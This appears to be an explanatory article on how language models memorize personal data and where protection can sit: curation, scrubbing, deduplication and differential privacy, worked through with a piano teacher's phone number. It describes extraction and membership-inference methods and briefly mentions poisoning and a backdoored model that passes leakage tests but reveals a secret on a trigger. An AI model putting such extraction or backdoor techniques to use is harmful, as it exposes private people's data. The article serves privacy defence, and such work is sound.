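# Where to place privacy protection when a language model may leak its training data

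## How language models come to hold personal data, and who tries to get it out

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the web. This text contains personal data, meaning information about identified or identifiable living people, such as names, home addresses, phone numbers and court records. The finished models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can reproduce some of the text word for word. Engineers and lawyers disagree about where to stop this. A developer can act on the training data, the training procedure, the finished model or its output, and a legislature can leave the courts to deal with disclosures after they happen.

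Personal data gets into training sets mostly because nobody removes it. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) lists the usual sources: scraped public pages, material bought from data brokers or licensed from platforms, and companies' records of their own users, including chatbot conversations. Researchers have found US Social Security numbers and the contents of breached databases in some training sets. Much of the rest was already public, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) points out that personal data is still personal data after it is published.

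### What training leaves in the weights

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in the text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step over the whole collection of text. The finished model consists of the adjusted weights and does not include the text itself.

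Most of the changes that training makes to the weights capture general patterns, since millions of pages share the same grammar and common facts. But the procedure does not distinguish between a rule of grammar and a street address. Yeong, in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, gives the example of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who lived at 38 Oxley Road. The name and the address occur together so often on the web that a model will complete one from the other. Yeong stresses that the model has no database record to look up and reproduces the address only as a probable sequence. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but whether it settles the legal status of the weights is a separate dispute.

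No general pattern predicts the digits of a private person's phone number, so a model can learn them only from the number's own appearances in the training data, which is why repetition matters so much. Nolte and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues (2022) with finding that memorization grows with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Later experiments have added detail about all three factors.

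The cleanest evidence that models recall personal data better when it is repeated comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on a filtered web corpus after inserting synthetic biographies into it 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The counts were assigned at random, so differences in recall between them must come from the copying. At 16 copies, an attacker who already had most of a biography could get the missing detail almost every time from a model with 8 billion weights. An attacker who had only the name did much worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes recall that also builds up from partly overlapping near-copies. When Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies with reworded biographies, name-only attacks on their larger model became more accurate at the high counts.

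Size probably matters because a larger model has room for details that a smaller one has to give up to learn general patterns. The 8-billion-weight Hubble model retained more than the 1-billion-weight version at the same number of copies, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar drop from 3 billion weights to 1 billion. A longer prompt matches fewer passages. Thousands of pages contain the words "call me on", but perhaps only one also contains the forty words before them.

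A developer controls two further conditions, the total amount of training text and when a particular text appears in training. The same inserted text left a weaker trace when Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When text appeared only in the first quarter of training, its trace had faded by the end, while text from the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread evenly throughout. King and Saade see a danger here for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller specialised collection, because it comes last and often uses a company's private records.

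It is less clear how well models memorize random-looking text. King and Saade write that uncommon data may be more likely to be memorized, while *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that less predictable text comes back with more wrong tokens. These claims may not conflict, since an odd string can leave a strong trace in a model and still come back with errors. For phone numbers the errors matter most, because a number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else. Wei and colleagues also found that email addresses and random ID strings behaved differently from other facts in the same biography, so results about prose may not hold for digits.

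### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is a model's retention of specific training examples, as opposed to general patterns. Extraction is the recovery of memorized training text from the model, usually by prompting it. Membership inference is determining whether a given record was in the training data, typically from the slightly higher probability that a model gives to text it has trained on. Membership inference yields no new text, but it can do harm by itself. For example, learning that a man's file was in a collection from an HIV clinic comes close to learning his diagnosis. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) note in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that there is debate about how well membership inference works on large language models.

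In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues queried GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of training passages word for word. Some were rare or sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The models of that period are long obsolete, but the test that grew out of this work is still standard.

The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training set, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In the simplest version the software always picks the most probable next token, so the passage either comes back or it doesn't. A finer version computes the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

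P(continuation | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly falls quickly with the passage's length. If each correct token has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce fifty in a row about once in 200 tries. At 0.99, it will do so about three times in five. A model that reliably completes fifty tokens must therefore be close to certain at nearly every step.

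The fifty-token threshold is a convention, but a much shorter one would count more predictable text as memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training set and 5,000 from articles written after the training cutoff. When they asked for only ten further tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but by their calibration about 1.84% would have matched without memorization, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leakage was predictable prose. With fifty tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

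So a low rate on this test can still be good evidence of memorization, but the test doesn't count everything a model has memorized. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data verbatim. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that memorization is very uneven across a training set, and that the version of the test that always picks the most probable token misses much of the text that repeated sampling would find.

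A model can also memorize text that is impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. Some of the remaining passages had probabilities so small that sampling them would take longer than the age of the universe. The researchers propose calling text extractable only if someone could get it out on a realistic budget, which depends on who is trying.

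### Five attackers

The people who might recover personal data from a model differ first in their access to the model. They are usually called "attackers", even when they mean no harm.

| Attacker | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Finished answers, after any filtering | The wording of a question |
| Skilled user of a hosted model | Answers to thousands of chosen prompts; on some services, token probabilities | Prompts and, where the service allows it, sampling settings |
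| Fine-tuning customer | Answers from their own altered copy | The weights, indirectly, through added training examples |
| Holder of the weights | Every weight, and the exact probability of any text | Everything, including filters and instructions around the model |
| Planter of training data | Their own documents; after release, whatever their other access allows | Part of what the model learns |

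The first two have only black-box access, meaning they can query the model but not inspect its internals. The holder of the weights has white-box access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can have white-box access to it.

Ordinary users rarely encounter memorized text by accident. Barmina and colleagues prompted three open models with everyday sentences and found that fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The share rose to between 9% and 14% when they used the opening of a real training document, as a skilled user would. With no prompt at all, one of the models produced such a run in 41% of outputs, though the longest matches were mostly code and coding exercises. These models had not received the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial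 products. Skilled users have extracted training text from those products too.

Chatbots give out real phone numbers in everyday use. Gizmodo (2026), relaying an investigation by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review, describes a software developer in Israel who began to get customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono*, reports on a man who heard from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies after Gemini and ChatGPT gave out his number by mistake. Neither case shows that a model memorized the number, because the chatbot may have found it through a live web search or made up a plausible number that happened to be his.

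A fine-tuning customer can alter a model's weights without ever seeing them. King and Saade cite research in which poisoning a small fraction of the training data made later extraction more effective, but they add that high-profile attacks of this kind have so far occurred mainly in academic and security testing. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) distinguish someone who adds documents to another party's training run from someone who controls the run. The person in control can do much more, including building a model that passes common leakage tests but still reveals a secret when triggered.

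An attacker's strength depends on prior knowledge as well as access, as the Hubble biographies showed. This knowledge varies independently of the kinds of access in the table. A former colleague with an ordinary chatbot account may know enough of a document to prompt for the rest, while a stranger with the weights may not know what to look for.

### Five layers of protection

Privacy protection can be applied at five layers. In the data layer, a developer removes repeated text (deduplication) and deletes or replaces personal details (scrubbing) before training. In the training algorithm, differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result. In the trained weights, unlearning alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. At the output, a filter outside the model blocks or masks text before the user sees it. The last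 layer is the law, which holds someone responsible after a disclosure and so may encourage care beforehand.

A claim that a layer holds up covers what the layer guarantees, against whom, and what happens when it fails. The guarantee may be that a number is absent, that it is hard to recover, or only that its owner has a claim for damages. A filter on a company's servers does nothing about a person running the same model at home. If a blocked phrase slips through the filter, the company can fix the fault that afternoon, but a number that scrubbing missed is in every copy of the weights, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

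### A phone number with seven unknown digits

Suppose a web page gives a piano teacher's name, the words "for lessons call", an area code, and seven more digits. The attacker knows everything except those seven digits and wants to find them. This example assumes that all ten million possible endings are equally likely beforehand, which is only approximately true under real numbering plans. The number appears on a single page in one version of the example, and on eight pages in the other because directories have copied the listing.

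Without the model, one guess at the seven digits has a one in ten million chance of being right, and a list of 3,000 different guesses has a 0.03% chance of including the right number. Che and colleagues measure extraction against this baseline, the best an attacker could do with a list of the same length and no leak. If training has raised the probability of the right digits to one in a thousand, a single sample from the model will almost certainly miss them, but 3,000 samples have a 95% chance of including them, because the chance of seeing a string of probability p at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker still has to find the right number in the list, which they can do by calling the numbers. Someone who has the model's weights doesn't need to sample, because they can compute the probability of each of the ten million endings and call the most likely numbers first.

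Seven digits are far shorter than fifty tokens, so the standard test does not directly apply to them. The objection to short matches is weaker here, however, because a model cannot guess seven arbitrary digits the way it can sometimes guess ten tokens of Wikipedia. This assumes that the prompt does not contain the digits and that the model cannot search the web.

It is unclear how much the seven extra copies help the attacker. Barmina and colleagues sorted their 50-token results by how often a passage occurred in the training data. Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, reproduced the passage in 0.9% of tries for passages that occurred once, 1.1% for those with two to nine copies, and 48.5% for those with ten or more. The figures for OLMo 3, a much larger model with a far bigger training set, were 0.2%, 0.9% and 2.8%. Eight copies fall in the middle group, where the gain over a single copy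 was slight for Comma and about fourfold for OLMo 3, and Comma's middle group held only 36 passages. None of these rates is specific to phone numbers, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption for the arithmetic, not an estimate for either version of the listing.

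## Keeping personal data out of the training set

If a developer removes every copy of the piano teacher's phone number before training, the model cannot memorize it. An attacker with the weights can still compute a probability for each of the ten million possible seven-digit endings, but calling the most probable numbers first is no better than calling numbers at random. This protection applies to every copy of the weights, whoever runs it, and matters most for open-weight models.

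Cleaning a dataset can also protect people's privacy in many models at once, since developers often train on the same collections of web text and images. For this reason, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixing a widely used dataset may do more good than dealing with each model trained on it.

To keep personal data out of the training set, the developer first has to find it. This protection also covers only the developer's own training run. A customer who fine-tunes the model on private records puts new personal data into the weights, and a chatbot with web search can look up personal data online.

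Developers usually apply coarse measures before fine ones. They choose which sites to copy, drop those whose owners object, delete repeated text and remove personal details from what remains. Some also replace real details with invented ones.

### Choosing sources and honouring opt-outs

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has drafted detailed requirements for private companies that train models on scraped web pages. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to this practice. The board adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the final requirements may differ.

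Before collecting anything, a developer should consider whether synthetic data would work instead, define precise criteria for what to collect, and draw up an inventory. Filters should exclude categories the model doesn't need, such as bank transactions or location data. The developer should also avoid sites that by their nature hold sensitive material, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and sites whose owners clearly oppose scraping. An owner can signal this with a CAPTCHA or with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should not access. The European Data Protection Board repeated the advice about such sites in a four-page plain-language summary in October, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026).

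The EDPB wants developers to use pattern-based filters during and after collection to catch data with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. Where feasible, developers should anonymize or pseudonymize real data, or replace it with synthetic data. The board lists further measures for companies whose legal case for scraping would otherwise fail because the harm to people outweighs the company's interest. These include opt-out lists that people can join before collection starts, prompt deletion of unneeded data, and deduplication.

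The board's list includes the suggestion that companies could leave out online directories in which anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details. This would make a large difference to the piano teacher. In the eight-page version of the example, it removes seven copies of the number without needing software to recognize phone numbers.

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions, is a well-documented example of honouring opt-outs. *Apertus* (2025) describes the process for the first version. The developers ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They fetched each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that site's pages from the whole collection, back to 2013. Most datasets that respect robots.txt apply only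 the rules in force on the day of the crawl. The stricter policy removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

Robots.txt is a weak instrument for privacy because the site's owner controls it, not the people its pages describe. The piano teacher has no say over a directory's file. When the Apertus developers could not fetch a file for a domain, they treated its pages as usable. The EDPB writes that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. The two positions are legally compatible, since the board expects most companies to rely on a legal ground other than consent, but a missing file is little evidence of anyone's wishes.

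Opt-out forms for individuals can only help people who discover that a dataset includes them. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B, a public set of image links and captions, and asked for the records to be removed. One of the people behind the dataset replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

Timing limits every kind of opt-out. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version of the model also applies opt-outs to older crawls. But they built it by training the first version's weights further, on 2 to 4 trillion additional tokens. A site that opted out after the first version was finished can keep its pages out of the added text, but not out of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first version.

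### Deduplication and the Hubble experiments

Deduplication software typically computes a short fingerprint for each document or passage and deletes any whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. Looser versions also delete passages that share most of their wording with an earlier one. Because the software doesn't need to identify personal data, it also reduces the number of copies of secrets that nobody thought to look for. Deduplication also helps with differential privacy, because repeated data can weaken the guarantee.

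The Hubble experiments give the best measure of what this achieves. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same web text, but inserted the chosen passages for only one model in each pair. To make the counts exact, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched an insertion. They placed each inserted text between two ordinary documents. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

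In the biography test, a well-informed attacker nearly always succeeded at 16 copies. To measure how detectable a single copy is, Wei and colleagues ran membership inference on passages from little-read books, using their larger model and 500 billion training tokens. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen inserted passage above one that was never inserted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple attack based on the model's probabilities scored 0.54 for passages inserted once, 0.56 for 4 copies, 0.73 for 16 and 0.996 for 64. Cutting 64 copies to one therefore reduces the attack from near certainty almost to chance. The test used book passages, but there is no obvious reason why removing duplicates wouldn't also make phone numbers harder to detect.

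A model can still leak text that appears only once in its training data if the training set is small. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron into a collection of Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned models on it. When they prompted the models with 25,000 unrelated snippets of web text, the models output some of the addresses. This fits the Hubble finding that models memorize a text less strongly when the training set is larger. Deduplication helps a company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer records much less than it helps a developer training on the whole web.

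Ordinary deduplication would also do little to protect the piano teacher. The original page and the seven directory pages surround the listing with different menus, advertisements and neighbouring entries, so they don't match as documents. Software that compared much shorter strings could find the repeated number, but it would also flag postcodes, prices and opening hours. Reworded copies also go undetected, and models can learn from them.

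### How a scrubber finds personal data

The simplest scrubber uses regular expressions, which are patterns that a program searches for in the text. The pattern for an email address, for example, is a run of permitted characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. This method takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of terabytes. The Apertus developers used it to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. They did not search for phone numbers, so the piano teacher's number would have gone into training intact unless the site had opted out.

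Pattern matching cannot find names, since they have no fixed format. A trained scrubber uses the surrounding words. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It is a language model that OpenAI converted from predicting text to labelling it. For each token, it computes 33 probabilities. One is for ordinary text, and the other 32 cover every combination of eight categories of personal data and four positions: the beginning, inside or end of an item, or the whole of a one-token item.

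In the teacher's listing, the first token of the phone number should be labeled as its beginning, the middle tokens as its inside, and the last token as its end. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could produce an invalid sequence, such as an ending without a beginning. A second program therefore scores whole sequences of labels and picks the best valid one. Users can adjust the scoring so that the filter removes more text and misses less personal data, or the reverse.

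A filter's precision is the share of flagged text that is personal data, and its recall is the share of personal data that it flags. On a large synthetic benchmark in six European languages, de Bourcy and colleagues measured 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall, counted by token. Some of the apparent false alarms were personal data that the benchmark's makers had failed to label, and correcting for these raised precision to 96.8%. On passwords and access keys in computer code, recall was 96.5% but precision was only 75.0%.

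Recall fell sharply in a harder test on short English examples generated by OpenAI. Some examples had a clue to the type of personal data before the item ("my landline number is"), some had the clue after it, and others had only the item.

| Recall of Privacy Filter | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
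| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Private web address | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Street address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

An email address is recognizable by its format, but ten digits alone could be a part number. The result for street addresses is more worrying, because the filter missed more than half of them even when the text before them clearly introduced an address. Web pages often put phone numbers and addresses in tables and footers with few words around them, so the right-hand column may be closer to real conditions than the benchmark is.

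The filter also had trouble with unusual formats. Recall was 67% for numbers spelled out as words and 63% for items broken up by odd spacing. Across thirteen other languages, it ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. It also dropped when the clue that identified an item as private was far from the item, as when a speaker says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. On a set of synthetic legal and medical questions, recall was 79.5% until the developers fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of that set's training examples, which raised it to 96%. A developer with a narrow collection can therefore do much better than the default by fine-tuning the filter, but nobody can label examples for every kind of page on the web.

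### How much gets through

Suppose that a scrubber misses any given copy of the piano teacher's number 5% of the time, and that each miss is independent of the others. If the number appears on one page, it survives in 5% of cases. If it appears on eight, the chance that the scrubber catches every copy is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so at least one copy survives in about 34% of cases. The words "for lessons call" come before the number, and Privacy Filter's recall for phone numbers with a clue in that position was 91.9%. If that is the chance of catching any one copy, at least one of eight survives about 49% of the time. With no clue at all, one almost always would.

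The scrubber's misses are probably not independent. Directories that copied the listing probably copied its layout too, so a scrubber that misses one copy is likely to miss others. If all eight copies survived or disappeared together, the number would get through in only 5% of cases, but the model would then train on all eight. With independent misses, when the number does get through, usually only one copy survives, which is much harder to extract.

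Even a scrubber with high recall misses a lot of personal data in a web-scale dataset. With 98% recall, it would miss two million of 100 million items. Hong and colleagues found leftovers on this scale when they audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images and captions. They found credit card and passport numbers, and they estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. The dataset's curators had used software to detect and blur faces. It found about 91% of faces in the curators' own comparison, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million in the dataset.

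CommonPool is for models that connect images with text, so these counts don't carry over exactly to language models. But it is drawn from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that also supplies much of the text for language models. FineWeb-2, the main multilingual source for Apertus, comes from the same archive. FineWeb-2's makers replaced email addresses and public IP addresses, but *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents another model trained on the dataset, notes that names and phone numbers may still be present. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) cites an audit by Elazar and colleagues that found personal data in older text collections, including C4 and The Pile.

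Personal data that curation misses can leak only if the model memorizes it and an attacker finds a prompt that brings it out, which rarely happens for an item that appears once in a very large training set. Incomplete curation can still reduce the number of people at risk and the number of copies of each person's data, but the developer can no longer claim that the model was never trained on personal data.

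### Replacing real data with synthetic data

Developers can replace a phone number with a marker or an invented number. Invented details keep the text natural, and replacing a real name with the same fake one throughout a document keeps it coherent. Developers can also generate whole documents, as Wei and colleagues did with most of their biographies. An attacker who extracts a generated document learns nothing about a real person.

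The EDPB recommends that developers consider using invented data before collecting any personal data. Software that replaces personal details in real documents, however, leaves in any that it fails to detect. Fully synthetic text avoids that problem, but the model that writes it may copy real people's details into it if it has memorized them. An invented phone number can also turn out to be somebody's real one. That person would then get calls meant for someone else, as happened to people whose numbers chatbots gave out by mistake. Using numbers that telephone authorities have reserved for fiction avoids this.

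### Facts that no detector recognizes

Much of what people want to keep private has no fixed format. A sentence on a village forum about the baker's eldest son leaving a clinic contains no names or digits, but everyone in the village knows who it is about. Privacy Filter has no category for health, religion or sexuality. De Bourcy and colleagues explain that it often keeps context that is not strongly tied to a person, and that changing its categories requires further training.

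Other facts become personal only in combination. One page may give a woman's name and employer, a second the employer's address, and a third the shifts worked at that address. A scrubber that processes one document at a time has no basis for deleting any of these. Wei and colleagues tested a related problem by inserting conversations under random usernames that revealed the speakers' tastes and circumstances. The models could sometimes match a username to the right description afterwards, although the researchers call such inference difficult. A model may also infer things about people who do not appear in the data, and curation cannot prevent this.

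The EDPB is among the regulators most insistent on careful collection, but it accepts that some of this material will get through. IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization AI web scraping guidelines* quotes Le Grand, an EDPB official, as saying that "it's quite difficult to have 100% assurance" of not collecting especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. Under the draft, a company that collects such data by accident may escape the usual prohibition if it filters before collection and deletes what it finds afterwards, including on a plausible request from the person concerned. It must also add protection at later layers by making the trained model resist extraction, filtering the output and continuing to monitor it.

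In its draft, the board acknowledges that developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour but objects that the draft's requirements do not always take these limits into account. A defender of curation can reply that the difficulty of unlearning is a reason to do more before training, when data is still easy to delete. That seems right, but it does not help with the baker's son, because developers would have to recognize the data about him before they could delete it.

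### What scrubbing costs

Removing text can make a model less useful. The Apertus developers did not scrub their mathematics and code because the patterns for personal data matched too many harmless strings. Scrubbers also delete the names of public figures by mistake when the context is unclear, and a model needs those names to answer ordinary questions about politics or history. Borkar and colleagues add that some uses, such as health care, may require personal data, so a developer cannot always remove it completely.

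Removing the most harmful personal details probably does little to reduce a model's usefulness. Almost no legitimate use of a general-purpose model depends on a private person's phone number, and replacing the number with a marker keeps the rest of the sentence intact. The closest test used images. Hong and colleagues report that the CommonPool curators trained models with and without blurred faces and found similar results on their benchmarks. Removing facts that have no fixed format would lose more useful text, since catching the sentence about the baker's son would mean deleting many harmless sentences about bakers.

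### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Borkar and colleagues found that whether a model leaks one person's details can depend on whose other details are in the training data. Adding some people's email addresses increased the extraction of other people's by as much as 7.5 times. Removing some addresses and retraining the model could also make others extractable that had not been before. The researchers cite earlier work in which removing some training examples made membership inference more accurate on those that remained. One possible explanation is that a model memorizes what is unusual compared with the rest of its data, so when the most unusual items are removed, the next most unusual stand out more.

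Placing sensitive data early in training can have a similar effect. The Hubble models lost texts that appeared only early in training, and Wei and colleagues recommend this placement. But Borkar and colleagues found that a model sometimes did not give out an address soon after training on it, then began to do so after training on other text. In their settings, this accounted for up to a third of the memorization. The trigger was usually text that shared a name with the address. When the researchers deleted such text and repeated that stretch of training, the model no longer gave out 167 of the 177 affected addresses. A developer who relies on early placement therefore needs to check the later training data, including any fine-tuning data.

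A defender of curation can answer that this kind of exposure requires some people's data to stay in the set. If a scrubber removes every email address, none is left to expose. This favours removing a whole category of data over removing people one at a time, since an individual opt-out leaves a neighbour's data in the set. The argument is weaker when the scrubber misses some of the data. If it deletes 98% of the phone numbers, the remaining 2% can still be exposed in this way, and they are likely to be the oddly formatted ones.

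It is also uncertain how far the effect extends to large training runs. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned models on small datasets. They mainly used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, though they saw late-emerging memorization in newer models too. Wei and colleagues found little interference when they trained separate models on only biographies and chats, only book passages, or only test questions. But that experiment compared different kinds of text, whereas the people most likely to affect one another are those with similar names and records. For now, a developer who removes a group of people's data and retrains the model should repeat the extraction tests on the people who remain in the dataset.

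## Limiting what training can absorb: differential privacy

Curation cannot protect personal data that nobody recognizes. Differential privacy (DP) avoids this problem because its limit applies equally to every training record, whether it contains the sentence about the baker's eldest son, a phone number or a password.

The best argument for differential privacy (DP) is that, unlike any other layer, it has a proof that covers attacks nobody has invented yet. A scrubber's recall and a model's score on an extraction test are measured on known data with known methods, so they can't rule out a better attack later. The DP proof assumes nothing about the attacker's method, computing power or prior knowledge, and it holds even if the attacker has downloaded the weights. However, the guarantee applies to single records, its strength depends on a number the developer chooses, and language models trained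 with DP from scratch have so far been small and weak.

### The definition

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomized training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

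Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Under differential privacy (DP), adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, an ε of 2 allows about 7.4, and an ε of 10 allows about 22,000. In pure DP, δ is zero. When δ is above zero, the e^ε limit can be exceeded in rare cases, so developers make δ tiny, commonly about one divided by the number of records.

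A "result" can be anything that depends on the weights, including a future attack printing the right phone number. Suppose the attack would have a one in ten million chance of printing the number if the model had never trained on the piano teacher's page. With ε at 2 and δ at zero, training on the page can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in ten million. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that this holds for every later use of the model, because anything people do with the finished weights is only further processing of a result that already satisfies DP.

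Differential privacy is defined by comparing a model with one trained on the same data minus a single record. If the remaining data reveals a fact in that record, a differentially private model may reveal it too. A model can also infer someone's likely income from their job and neighbourhood without breaking the guarantee, because it would have made the same inference without that person's record.

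### How DP-SGD works

Most developers who use DP train with an algorithm called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each batch of examples: a list of small changes, one per weight, that would make the model predict those examples better. DP-SGD limits and blurs each example's part in that list. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, describe each round of training in roughly these steps:

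1. Pick a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch, and shrink any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. The clipped gradient is g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. Most versions then divide by the batch size.
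4. Adjust the weights, and start again with a new batch.

Every round of training weakens the privacy guarantee. Accounting software calculates the total ε from the noise, the batch size, the number of rounds and the number of records. Developers usually choose ε first and use the software to calculate how much noise they need.

The main large-scale example is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained from scratch with DP and released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that training took 100,000 rounds, with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences and a σ of 0.61. A single sequence can shift the sum by at most C in any one direction, while the noise in that direction is typically about 0.61C. A pattern present in 1% of the batch can shift the sum by up to 5,180C, so the model can still learn grammar.

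Noise of that size would not hide one sequence very well by itself. Random sampling provides the rest of the protection, because an attacker doesn't know which rounds a given sequence affected. The training set has 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence had roughly a one in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch.

Clipping without noise has no such guarantee, and its effects are inconsistent. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on email addresses and phone numbers that appeared up to 50 times each. Clipping alone reduced leakage in some cases, but for Gemma 3 1B it raised the recovery rate for items that appeared 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%.

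The proof applies to the algorithm on paper, and real code can differ from it. Wang and colleagues found that many published analyses ignore the division in step 3. If the divisor depends on the number of records, the scale of the noise hints at whether one record is missing. They audited four implementations on sets of only four or five images, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantee. This was close to the worst case, because one record makes a large difference to a set that small. Their calculations suggest, however, that some implementations also fail to meet their guarantees with 60,000 images. They did not audit VaultGemma, but its accounting compares datasets of equal size, one of which has a blank in place of a record, so its divisor should reveal nothing.

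### A ceiling on extraction

The definition limits how much probabilities can change, but a person whose number is in the data wants to know the chance that somebody extracts it. Che and colleagues prove an upper bound on that chance. If κ (kappa) is the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret without the model, the attacker's chance of extracting it from a DP model is at most 1 − f(κ), where f depends on the strength of the guarantee.

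The function f comes from a different problem, detecting whether a record was in the training data. For a detector with false-alarm rate α, f(α) is the lowest possible miss rate. Any extraction attack can serve as a detector that reports the record as present whenever the attack produces the right secret. If the record was absent, the attack succeeds only by luck, with probability at most κ, so the detector's false-alarm rate is at most κ. If the record was present, the attack fails with probability at least f(κ), so it succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ).

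Under pure DP the ceiling is the smaller of two numbers:

e^ε × κ  and  1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

For the piano teacher's number, κ is one in ten million with a single guess. When ε is 2, the first number is smaller, so the ceiling is about 7 in 10 million. Sending more prompts doesn't raise the ceiling, because only the number of final guesses counts. With a list of 3,000 guesses, κ rises to 0.03% and the ceiling to 0.22%, compared with a 95% chance of success in the earlier example without DP.

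Copies in separate records weaken the protection quickly. Using the ceiling for one copy as the new κ in the formula gives the ceiling for two copies, and each further copy requires the same substitution again.

| Records containing the number | Ceiling, one guess | Ceiling, 3,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in 10 million | 0.22% |
| 2 | 5 in 1 million | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 7 | 12% | over 99.9% |
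| 8 | 88% | over 99.9% |

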